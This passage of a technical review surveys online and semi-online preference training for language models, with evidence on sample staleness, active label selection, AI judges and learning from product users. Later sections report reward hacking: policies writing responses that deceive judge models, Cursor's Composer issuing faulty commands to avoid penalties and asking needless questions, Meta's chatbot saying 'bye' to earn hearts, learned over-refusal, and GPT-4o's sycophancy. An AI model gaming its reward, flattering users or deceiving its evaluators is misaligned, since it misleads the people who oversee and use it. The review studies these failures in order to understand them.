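- *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) keeps old responses in a shared store, with a loss designed for samples from other policies. It alternates between drawing the newest responses and drawing high-scoring ones, because training only on high scorers can make the policy's output too uniform.

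For rewards that a program can check, *GAC* (2026) reports that existing correction methods lost four to five points of accuracy on Qwen3-8B when the samples were 16 updates old. A new correction to the gradient scored 53.7% with samples of that age, compared with 53.8% for fully fresh samples.

### Refreshing the generator every few updates

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* has the most direct evidence on how far refreshing the model that generates responses closes the gap between fixed-dataset and fully online training. Its semi-online runs use the DPO loss and refresh this generator every 5 to 100 updates. In the offline version, the generator never changes, so every response comes from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

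For the chat task, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A ready-made reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a training pair. All versions used the same reward model, the same penalty strength and a fixed reference model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, judged by GPT-4o.

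| Training on chat | Average sample age | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline | Grows throughout | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Refresh every 10 updates | 4.5 | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Refresh every 5 updates | 2 | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Fully online | 0 | 83.1% | 50.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, refreshing every ten updates recovered 95% of the gap between offline and fully online training, and refreshing every five recovered 85%. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 39% and 95% respectively. The 39% looks like an outlier, because the same policy recovered 93% and 97% of the gap when the researchers scored each benchmark with the other judge. Refreshing twice as often helped on Arena-Hard but hurt on AlpacaEval 2, so the difference between the two intervals may just be chance variation between training runs.

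The gap is very large given that the offline responses came from the starting model, which usually makes offline training work better. The runs lasted up to 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, enough for 48 passes over the prompts. On every pass, the offline policy trained only on the starting model's responses, while the others trained on improved ones. The KL penalty was also weak, which let the policy move far from the starting model. A short run with a stronger penalty would probably have a smaller gap, so refreshing the responses could recover less.

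In the verifiable task, the policy solved mathematics problems and a program checked its answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests.

| Training on mathematics | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Refresh every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Refresh every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
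| Fully online | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |

On NuminaMath, which has the smallest standard errors (about half a point), refreshing every 100 updates recovered 91% of the gap between offline and online training, and refreshing every ten recovered 94%. But the semi-online and online runs also updated the reference model during training, and the offline run did not. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, changing only the reference accounted for most of the gain, so updating the reference could explain some of the improvement here.

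Training on the chat task was too unstable when the generator changed only every 100 updates, but the age of the samples may not be the only reason. In that interval, the policy would have gone through all 1,000 chat prompts about three times, but would have seen only 6,400 of the more than 261,000 mathematics problems. The chat runs also used a penalty a tenth as strong and optimiser settings that the researchers found more prone to sudden divergence. A test with more prompts and a stronger penalty could show whether the longer interval can also work for chat.

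A production system gives some support for longer intervals between refreshes. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. In each phase, the model writes candidate queries, the service's relevance model scores them, and the rewriting model makes one training pass over the resulting pairs before the next refresh. Its developers say their experience agrees with the finding that semi-online training closes most of the gap. They also see an advantage in running the scoring at quiet times, when it doesn't compete with users' searches.

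On current evidence, refreshing the samples every five or ten updates closes roughly 80% to 100% of the gap for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a pairwise loss. The interval can probably be longer if the policy changes little with each update. It may need to be shorter with PPO, a small policy or a task that requires a big change in behaviour. For example, Tajwar and colleagues saw a benefit from fresher samples when a policy had to learn to be brief, even though their oldest samples were only three updates old.

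Refreshing the samples every ten updates still means about 150 refreshes in a run of 1,500 updates. That is practical only because a reward model can score new responses immediately, whereas people can't label at that pace. At 39 seconds per update, the speed of the asynchronous chatbot run, a policy that trained without a break would make about 15,500 updates in a week. The tolerance for samples ten or even 100 updates old therefore gives little reason to expect that weekly human labels are nearly as good as continuous ones.

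## Updating after every small batch and choosing what to ask

People can't label as fast as a policy can train, but a team can pause training while they label. If the team makes one small update each to the reward model and the policy after every few dozen labels, people always judge responses from a nearly current policy. The team can also use the current reward model to choose which two responses people compare next.

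Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both ideas together in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a policy trained on 200,000 labels collected beforehand. The labels came from a simulator rather than people.

### Four labelling schedules

All four versions start from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised training and use the same 200,000 prompts, on topics such as writing, coding and science. For each prompt, the simulated labeller chooses between two responses. The prompts come in batches of 64, so one pass takes 3,125 batches.

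| Schedule | Source of the labelled responses | When the reward model and policy change | Which two responses the labeller compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial model | Once, after all the labels are in | A random pair |
| Periodic | Policy from the end of the previous round | Every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels | A random pair |
| Online | Current policy | After every batch of 64 labels | Two of 16 responses, at random |
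| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | After every batch of 64 labels | The two of 16 whose comparison should be most informative |

The periodic schedule is batched labelling with about eight rounds. In each round, the team trains a new reward model and a new policy from the initial weights, using all the labels so far. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter rounds give better results but soon require too much computation. With rounds of 25,600 labels, the successive reward models process about 920,000 labels in total. Retraining from scratch after every batch of 64 would raise that to more than 300 million. The online versions avoid this retraining by making small adjustments to the existing models after each batch.

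The researchers measure quality on 1,000 unused prompts by comparing the trained policy's most likely response with the initial model's. The win rate is the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained policy's response.

### One online update

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The labeller compares two of the 16, picked at random.
3. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 new choices.
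4. The updated reward model scores the responses, and the policy takes a step using two pairs per prompt: the labelled pair, and the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
5. The policy takes a further step on another 64 prompts, using pairs selected by score alone.

The system therefore generates about 32 responses for every label. Reaching 20,000 labels takes 313 updates and some 640,000 responses.

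Each policy step raises a response's log-probability with weight $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the reward model's probability that the response beats the one it is paired with. A response with a 70% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.2, and its rival gets −0.2, which lowers the rival's log-probability. A penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent weights rather than to the initial model.

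With this rule alone, the online policy improves for a while and then gets much worse. Wolf and colleagues saw something similar when policies continued from their latest weights. Asghari and colleagues could avoid or delay the collapse by returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate, but both led to worse results. Instead, they add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge:

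$$\text{weight} = p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon.$$

They don't give the value of $\epsilon$. If it were 0.05, the weights in the example would become 0.25 and −0.15, so the pair would get a small push upwards overall.

They also don't explain why the nudge works. If the policy sampled freely, the constant would have no effect on average, because pushing up every response as often as it occurs leaves the distribution unchanged. But the system collects responses by sampling each token from only the five most likely, so the constant moves probability towards those tokens and away from unlikely ones. Pushing losing responses down does the opposite, since some of the probability they lose goes to unlikely tokens. The nudge may work by stopping unlikely tokens from accumulating probability, though this is a guess.

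The best attempt to update the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the online system. This fits the earlier evidence that a separate reward model makes better use of the same labels.

### How the system chooses a pair

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. Finding the most informative one requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, so in the fourth schedule Asghari and colleagues attach 100 pairs of small networks to the model. In each pair of networks, one has fixed random weights and the other learns from the labels. Adding in their outputs gives 100 slightly different reward models that share one large network. Their scores tend to be similar for responses like those already labelled and to differ elsewhere. The team calls the combined model an epistemic neural network, and it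 is only a few per cent larger than the original reward model.

For each pair of responses, every member of this ensemble predicts the probability that the first response wins. The system sends the labeller the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.

The system asks about the pair on which the members' predictions vary most, which is not necessarily the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. Suppose every member gives the first response of one pair a 50% chance of being chosen. The labeller's answer can't show which members predict better, because they all made the same prediction. For another pair, half the members predict 10% and half predict 90%. The average is again 50%, but the variance is 0.16 instead of zero. The system asks about this second pair because either answer will count heavily against half of the members.

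One example prompt in the paper is a request to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the labeller's choice shows which reading is right.

The ensemble affects only the choice of questions. A single reward estimate still trains the policy, much as in the plain online version.

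The same group had tried a related method in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). It draws two members of an ensemble at random, takes the response each one scores highest, and has the labeller compare the two. This method also needed far fewer labels than random choice, but the labels trained only the reward model, and the language model stayed fixed.

### What the tenfold saving consists of

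At a dollar per label, the saving would cut a $200,000 bill to less than $20,000. This saving reflects the combined effect of updating frequently and choosing which questions to ask. Asghari and colleagues plot all four schedules but quantify only the gap between the first and the last. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, the middle two help but don't close the gap.

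The offline and periodic versions train their policies by the same rule, so the difference between their curves is good evidence of what fresh labels add. But the two versions are identical for the first 25,600 labels, because the periodic version's first round also uses the initial model's responses. The headline comparison is at 20,000 labels, before the periodic policy starts its second round, so the tenfold figure can't show how much a team with 20,000 labels would lose by collecting them in, say, five rounds of 4,000.

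The online version updates more often than the periodic one, but it also has the nudge, continues from its latest weights, and trains on the best and worst of 16 responses. The offline and periodic policies train on random pairs of their own responses. Noukhovitch and colleagues also found that training on the best and worst responses helped, even without new human labels. Some of the online version's lead may therefore come from these other differences rather than from more frequent labels.

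The last step, from random questions to chosen ones, gives the clearest comparison. The ensemble version also has a larger scoring layer, but the researchers found that a similar layer didn't help the other three versions. So the gap between the two online curves is mostly due to the choice of questions, at least for this simulator.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion labels collected offline. To get this figure, they fit the win rate after $n$ labels with

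$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

using separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. A larger $b$ means that the win rate approaches 100% faster. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain grows as

$$\text{gain}(n) \propto n^{\,b_{\text{explore}}/b_{\text{offline}} - 1}.$$

A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that the ratio of the two exponents is about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. A ratio of 1.9 would give a gain of about 340 at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500.

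A billion offline labels is also 5,000 times the 200,000 used in the experiment. The formula assumes that offline training would eventually reach a win rate of 100%. If its win rate levelled off below that, offline training might never match the other method, however many labels it used, and the gain would then have no finite value. The paper cites earlier work in which much larger preference datasets improved RLHF only slightly.

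The measured tenfold gain is much better supported, but other teams would have difficulty checking it. The researchers say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results, and the prompts are internal to Google. There seems to be no published replication.

### What real labellers would change

The simulated labeller is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scores both responses, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a probability of preferring each one, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. It is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, so the policy has to learn preferences more complex than a model of its own size would have.

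The same simulator also scores the final policies, so a policy that learns the simulator's quirks scores higher for it, and a more efficient learner may learn them sooner. Human comparisons would test whether the tenfold gain holds for human preferences. The Weekly Salt likewise finds the result solid within the simulator but weaker evidence about real annotators, other prompts or stronger base models.

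The most obvious change would be the wait for labels between updates. The 25 labellers in the earlier worked example work in shifts around the clock and produce 4,000 labels every 24 hours, so each batch of 64 would take them about 23 minutes. They would finish 20,000 labels in five days and 200,000 in 50, so needing only the smaller number would save 45 days. But the processors would probably be idle for most of the time between batches.

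The team could reduce the idle time by keeping a queue of 1,000 questions, as Ziegler and colleagues did, but the answers would then arrive about 16 updates late. The delay might not harm the policy much, but it would make the choice of questions worse. Until the first answers arrive, the ensemble's predictions would still disagree about the same things, so the system could send many versions of one question.

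Disagreement between people would cause other problems. If labellers clicked at random 30% of the time, a label on a closely matched pair would carry only about half as much information. Random clicks would hurt offline training too, so the ratio between the methods might stay about the same. Systematic differences between people are harder to handle. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, point out that pooled preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities, so a simulator that assigns scores never produces such a cycle.

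Labellers also differ in skill. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* includes an algorithm that models each labeller's competence and uses this when learning from their choices. This considerably reduced its losses, but only in a simple simulation with linear rewards and no language model.

Changes in users' tastes would be harder to notice. The ensemble's members become more alike as labels accumulate, so if tastes then changed, the members could all be wrong in the same way. With no disagreement between them, the system would have no basis for choosing questions about the change. Bad labels would also be harder to remove. This system updates both models after every 64 labels, so the team would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat everything done since.

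### When random questions do as well

A smaller study the following month found almost no benefit from choosing questions. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active choice in online DPO, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The active method first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs whose implicit rewards differ most. Reward models and GPT-5 models provided the labels.

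Active choice gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random choice. When Qwen3-1.7B was the policy and Skywork, a strong reward model, was the judge, models trained with either method won about 50% to 60% of comparisons against the starting model. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice did better for the same policy. Active choice also made each cycle about 20 times slower.

This doesn't contradict the DeepMind result, because the selection rules are very different. A large difference in implicit reward means that the policy already strongly favours one response. The DeepMind rule looks for pairs on which the ensemble members disagree, and can pass over a pair if they all pick the same winner. Oh and colleagues also lacked the separate reward model that Asghari and colleagues found important. When training barely improves on the starting model, better questions can't help much.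 The slowdown would matter less with human labellers, since their time usually costs far more than the extra computing.

Active choice did sometimes prevent a collapse in general ability. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with random questions, its average score on ability tests fell by 10 to 12 points, with very large differences between runs. With chosen questions, the average barely changed. The benefit was much smaller for the other models. Win rate, the only measure the DeepMind comparison reports, is a poor measure on its own. In these experiments, policies trained against a weak judge could win more than 90% of its comparisons while losing more than ten points on the ability tests.

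### Whether theory calls for exploration

In reinforcement learning theory, exploration means trying an option because its value is uncertain, even if another looks better. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a standard form of exploration called optimism, which assumes that an uncertain option is as good as it plausibly could be. Calculating how uncertain a large language model is about every response is very difficult, so it would help if a policy could learn well without that calculation.

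In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that greedy sampling can be efficient under certain conditions. A greedy method treats the current reward estimate as correct, computes the best KL-penalised policy for it, and samples from that policy, so the sampling is still random despite the name. In each round of their algorithm, the labeller compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference model.

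The proof depends on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward estimate changes each response's probability by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ in either direction. A few misleading labels therefore can't reduce a response's probability to zero, so the policy still samples it and new labels can correct the estimate.

Wu and colleagues measure regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best one over $T$ rounds. With greedy sampling, regret grows no faster than $\log T$, which matches the earlier guarantees for optimism. The previous rate for general preferences was $\sqrt{T}$, which grows about 32-fold between a thousand rounds and a million, while $\log T$ only doubles.

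However, the bound also contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million when $\beta = 0.05$. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the penalty is light, which is also when a mistaken estimate can move the policy furthest from the reference model. The guarantee also doesn't help much with good responses that the reference model almost never writes. In the worst case, even an online learner that starts from the reference model needs exponentially many samples to find them.

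*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives greedy methods an even stronger guarantee for an easier goal. The guarantee covers only whether the reward model ranks the best response first, and ignores how often the policy produces the others. By this measure, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long online training continues. With labels collected offline, the expected loss shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. Fresh labels might therefore add little if ranking the best response first were all that mattered.

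The exponential rate requires the best response to every prompt to beat all others by a fixed margin, under every reward function the learner considers. This easily fails, for example when the responses include "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because people would have almost no preference between them. Choosing either of two equally good answers does no harm, but the rate still depends on the margin between them. A real system also can't rank every possible response, so it has to use the best of those it samples.

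### How few rounds are enough

Most of these greedy algorithms update after every comparison. Ye and colleagues instead study large batches, because updating a language model takes a lot of computation. Their algorithm uses two policies. One is the best policy according to the labels so far. The other explores by generating responses whose comparison with the first policy's responses has the most uncertain outcome.

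The number of rounds, $T$, depends on a quantity called the eluder coefficient, which measures how long new policies can keep producing comparisons that the earlier labels say little about. If the coefficient is $d$, about $2d$ rounds are enough. To get within an error $\epsilon$ of the best policy with probability $1-\delta$, each round needs

$$m = \frac{18\,T \log(2T|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

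labels, where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of preference models that the learner considers. Greater accuracy therefore requires larger rounds rather than more of them. If $d$ is 10, then 20 rounds are enough for any accuracy, and halving the error quadruples the size of each round.

The formula isn't useful for planning a budget. With a million candidate models, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 740,000 labels in each of the 20 rounds. It's also not known what the eluder coefficient of a real language model is.

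In their experiment, Ye and colleagues used only three rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter model and another model as the labeller. They replaced the exploring policy with a simple substitute, the best of four responses. The resulting model beat an offline IPO policy in 78% of comparisons, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% to 17.7%. We can't attribute the gain to exploration, because they didn't test a version without the substitute and finding the best of four took extra judgments.

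Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that a few rounds can be enough without exploration. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one, so its responses make the next batch more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor in each round. If each round halves the error, seven rounds reduce it more than 100-fold. In the worst case, a method limited to the initial policy's responses would need 10,000 times as many labels to reduce the error 100-fold.

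That analysis assumes a simple linear model of rewards and a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. It describes the stage when poor coverage is the main obstacle. Rapid shrinkage can't continue forever at a fixed batch size, because random variation in the choices keeps the error from falling faster than roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ labels. Kim and colleagues also design a sampling scheme that needs only two rounds. It chooses comparisons in advance to cover every direction in which rewards could vary, which is hard to do for all the responses a language model might write.

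These results are consistent with a tenfold saving from better questions, because a constant factor doesn't affect the growth rates. The guarantees for greedy and optimistic methods grow at the same rate, which suggests that exploration saves a roughly constant proportion of labels. If the projected thousandfold saving depends on a gain that keeps growing with the number of labels, that gain would more plausibly come from labelling the current policy's responses, which a team can also do in rounds.

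## Faster sources of feedback: AI judges and product users

Teams collect labels in batches largely because paid labellers need time to read and vendors have to schedule them in advance. Another language model can compare two responses in seconds. A company with a popular product can also learn from its users, who read the model's output anyway and often show what they think of it. Both sources can quickly provide labels on responses from a nearly current policy.

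Labels from these sources measure something slightly different, though. An AI judge's label records the response another model chose, which may not be the one people prefer. A user typically sees only one response, and a click records an immediate reaction rather than a considered comparison.

### A judge in the training loop

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, put an AI judge directly into DPO training. (This is a different Guo from the one behind PRO.) Their method, online AI feedback or OAIF, repeats four steps:

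1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Ask the judge which is better, once with the responses in each order, and average the results, because a judge may favour whichever response comes first or second.
3. Treat the two responses and the choice as fixed data, and compute the DPO loss.
4. Update the policy, and use the new weights for the next prompt.

There is no reward model to refit. The policy was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was a large version. Human raters compared the results with those of ordinary DPO on existing human labels:

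| Task | OAIF better | Tie | Offline DPO better | Average quality out of 5, OAIF and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

On summaries, the online versions of two other pairwise losses, IPO and SLiC, won 65% and 71% of comparisons with their offline versions. OAIF produced longer responses, which raters often favour, but its summaries scored higher even when compared with others of the same length.

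These comparisons changed the labeller as well as the age of the labels. Guo and colleagues varied the size of the judge and used another model, Gemini Pro, to compare the resulting policies with offline DPO. The win rate over offline DPO was 82% with the large judge, 47% with a small one and 36% with one the same size as the policy. Human raters scored the weakest judge's policy about the same as offline DPO, with averages of 3.41 and 3.46. So fresh labels from a weak judge were no better than old labels from people, and much of the gain in the table must depend on having a strong judge.

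Another test kept the same source of preferences but put a reward model between the judge and the policy. The researchers ran online DPO with a frozen reward model trained on the large judge's labels, and the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy that used the judge directly. Staleness may explain part of that gap. But a reward model is also an imperfect copy of the judge, even on the responses it was trained on, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

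A team can also change what an AI judge rewards by editing its instructions. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer short or very short answers, the average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40, respectively. Quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, but stayed above the starting model's 3.19. With human labellers, the same change would require new labels and a new reward model.

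In later work, the AI judge scores responses instead of choosing between them. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Direct Advantage Regression* that AI scores agree with people more often than AI choices do, and that training on the scores outperforms OAIF. Models judged the comparison with OAIF, so it is weaker evidence than the human ratings above.

### How recent open models use judges

Developers of open models now commonly generate candidate responses with the model they are about to train and score them with another model. In a typical case, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the team reused 60,850 prompts from supervised training, generated four responses to each with the supervised model, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash score them. They combined the scores with measures of length and reasoning language to produce 12,204 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, using roughly one prompt in five.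 They collected no human preference labels because they lacked the resources.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, used a similar method for a family of Japanese models, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge and the best and worst of four responses as the preference pair. They ruled out OpenAI's proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama as judges because the licence terms either restrict training on the outputs or might restrict how others can use the resulting model. A team that wants to release its model freely may therefore have to use a weaker judge than the best available, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the judge's strength matters.

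Both teams generated their pairs once, before DPO started, so they were still training on a fixed dataset. Labelling speed no longer required this, since a fast judge would have let them sample new pairs every few updates. Neither team reported testing whether new pairs would have helped, and they may well have kept the dataset fixed for simplicity.

For the small models in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), an in-house reward model scored the writing samples, but people still built and labelled the preference pairs for instruction following. For safety, the team first used human-written refusals as the preferred responses. The model assigned this text very low probability, and training on it made the model refuse too often and lose other skills. Refusals generated by the model itself avoided both problems, which fits the earlier finding that offline training works better on responses close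 to the policy's own.

### Fixed judges and updated judges

An AI judge that was never trained on an old policy's responses can't become outdated the way a reward model does as the policy changes. But if the judge's weights and instructions stay the same, so do its errors, and the policy can learn to exploit them throughout the training run.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with AI judges, points out that training can reinforce a flawed kind of response only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, and calls for auditing both models before training. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the study's starting policy fell into any of 14 known families of exploits. Such rare responses can still have a large effect under GRPO, because it scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt. If the judge accepts only one of eight responses,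 that response gets an advantage of about 2.6, whereas if it accepts four, each gets 1. On a hard prompt, the single accepted response may well be an exploit.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against fixed judges of up to 14 billion parameters and used scores from gpt-oss-120b as the measure of true quality. With judges that scored responses without reasoning first, the training score kept rising while the gpt-oss-120b score began to fall, which is ordinary over-optimisation. With judges that reasoned before scoring, both scores rose, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to write ones that deceived the judges, including gpt-oss-120b. One 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of comparisons on a public creative writing benchmark with such responses.

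That result weakens the common safeguard of checking a policy with a second, stronger judge. Testing the judges beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because after fine-tuning the two kinds of judge differed little on a fixed test set. They still led to very different policies.

A panel of judges, like an ensemble of reward models, keeps the errors its members share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds this for judges, and also finds that a judge's systematic rejections of good answers pass to the trained model. If every judge rejects a certain kind of correct answer, the policy learns to refuse questions that call for it.

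The alternative is to update the judge as the policy changes. *D2PO* (2024) did this with new preference labels collected during training, and needed fewer human labels than other methods. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much updating the judge helps. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. Each time, a copy of the same model was the regular judge, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert who could grade only a small share of the responses.

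Without updates to the judge, the policies over-optimised within a few hundred steps and achieved only 8% (stories) and 39% (plans) of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores. Fine-tuning the judge every few hundred steps on the expert's written assessments of recent responses raised this to about 80% for stories with up to 20 times fewer expert grades than direct training, and to 100% with three times fewer. For plans, it reached 100% with ten times fewer. Adding the expert's feedback to the judge's prompt instead of fine-tuning recovered at most about 35% of the gain. For stories, rewriting the judge's rubric again after the first revision hardly helped.

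Even with these savings, a lot of grading remains. Ye and Benton's figures imply that direct training on stories used about 150,000 expert grades, so a third as many would be about 50,000. At ten minutes per written assessment, a human expert would need more than 8,000 hours. The version with 20 times fewer grades would take about 1,250 hours. Keeping a judge up to date therefore requires rounds of human labelling again, although the rounds are smaller and the judge can keep working between them.

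### Learning from what users do

A product's users can rate each new version of a model as soon as they have it. The fastest published examples come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's figures and Meta's, discussed below, are self-reported, and nobody outside the companies has checked them.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward in simplified form. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

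$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when users would accept it more than a quarter of the time. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code. This method doesn't need pairs of responses or a reward model, because the user's action supplies the reward directly.

Like PPO, the method assumes that the current policy made the suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so even this short interval yields enough data. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the improvement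 came almost entirely from showing them fewer bad ones.

Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). Cursor reports that each cycle takes about five hours and includes regression tests before release. Meta has used a slower version of the idea. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to a million responses from the Meta AI chatbot, some of which users had marked with a heart. They combined this model with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

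| Product | User signal | Interval between versions | Effect the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | 1.5 to 2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, acceptance rate up 28% |
| Cursor Composer | Responses to its work, including its edits | About 5 hours | Edits that stay in the code up 2.3%, dissatisfied follow-ups down 3.1% |
| Meta AI | Heart reactions | Not given; training takes 1 to 2 days | Hearts up 9.7% with a small weight on them, 28% with a larger one |

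Users give far less feedback on a chatbot than on code suggestions. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, so a 28% increase adds roughly 280 hearts per million messages. Users who leave hearts may also differ from those who don't. A single user provides far too little data, since Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 responses to change a model's behaviour visibly.

### Correct labels for the wrong goal

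With the larger weight on hearts, Meta's chatbot said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.7%, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the version with the smaller weight.

The labels were accurate, since users often do leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model had also predicted heart rates across ten earlier versions of the chatbot with a correlation of 0.95, but nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts. Fresh data might not fix this kind of error, because if users keep sending hearts with their goodbyes, labels on the new policy's responses will still favor goodbyes.

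Cursor found that Composer also exploited loopholes in its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued a faulty command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing faulty commands on tasks where it would probably fail. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code that it never wrote. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it computed the reward.

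Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to sustain with real users, who are trying to get work done, than in a simulation, as long as the reward captures what users want. That condition can easily fail, as it did with the second loophole. The reward didn't discourage the extra questions, and the team noticed them by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

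The best-known failure of user feedback happened at OpenAI, which released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another day.

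The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Those changes also included fresher data and new ways to use memory, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates their effects. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but they have not been shown to be its only cause.

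A modest extra reward could tip the balance. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary reward but two points higher on user ratings. If ratings have a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall. With a weight of 0.6, it is 0.2 points ahead. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, this change in weight moves the optimal policy from giving the flattering answer about a fiftieth as often as the honest one to giving it about seven times as often.

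Newer ratings wouldn't have changed this calculation. They can correct an outdated reward model, but they don't make users' reactions a better measure of what the team wants. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records that a person enjoyed an answer, but not whether they later regretted following it.

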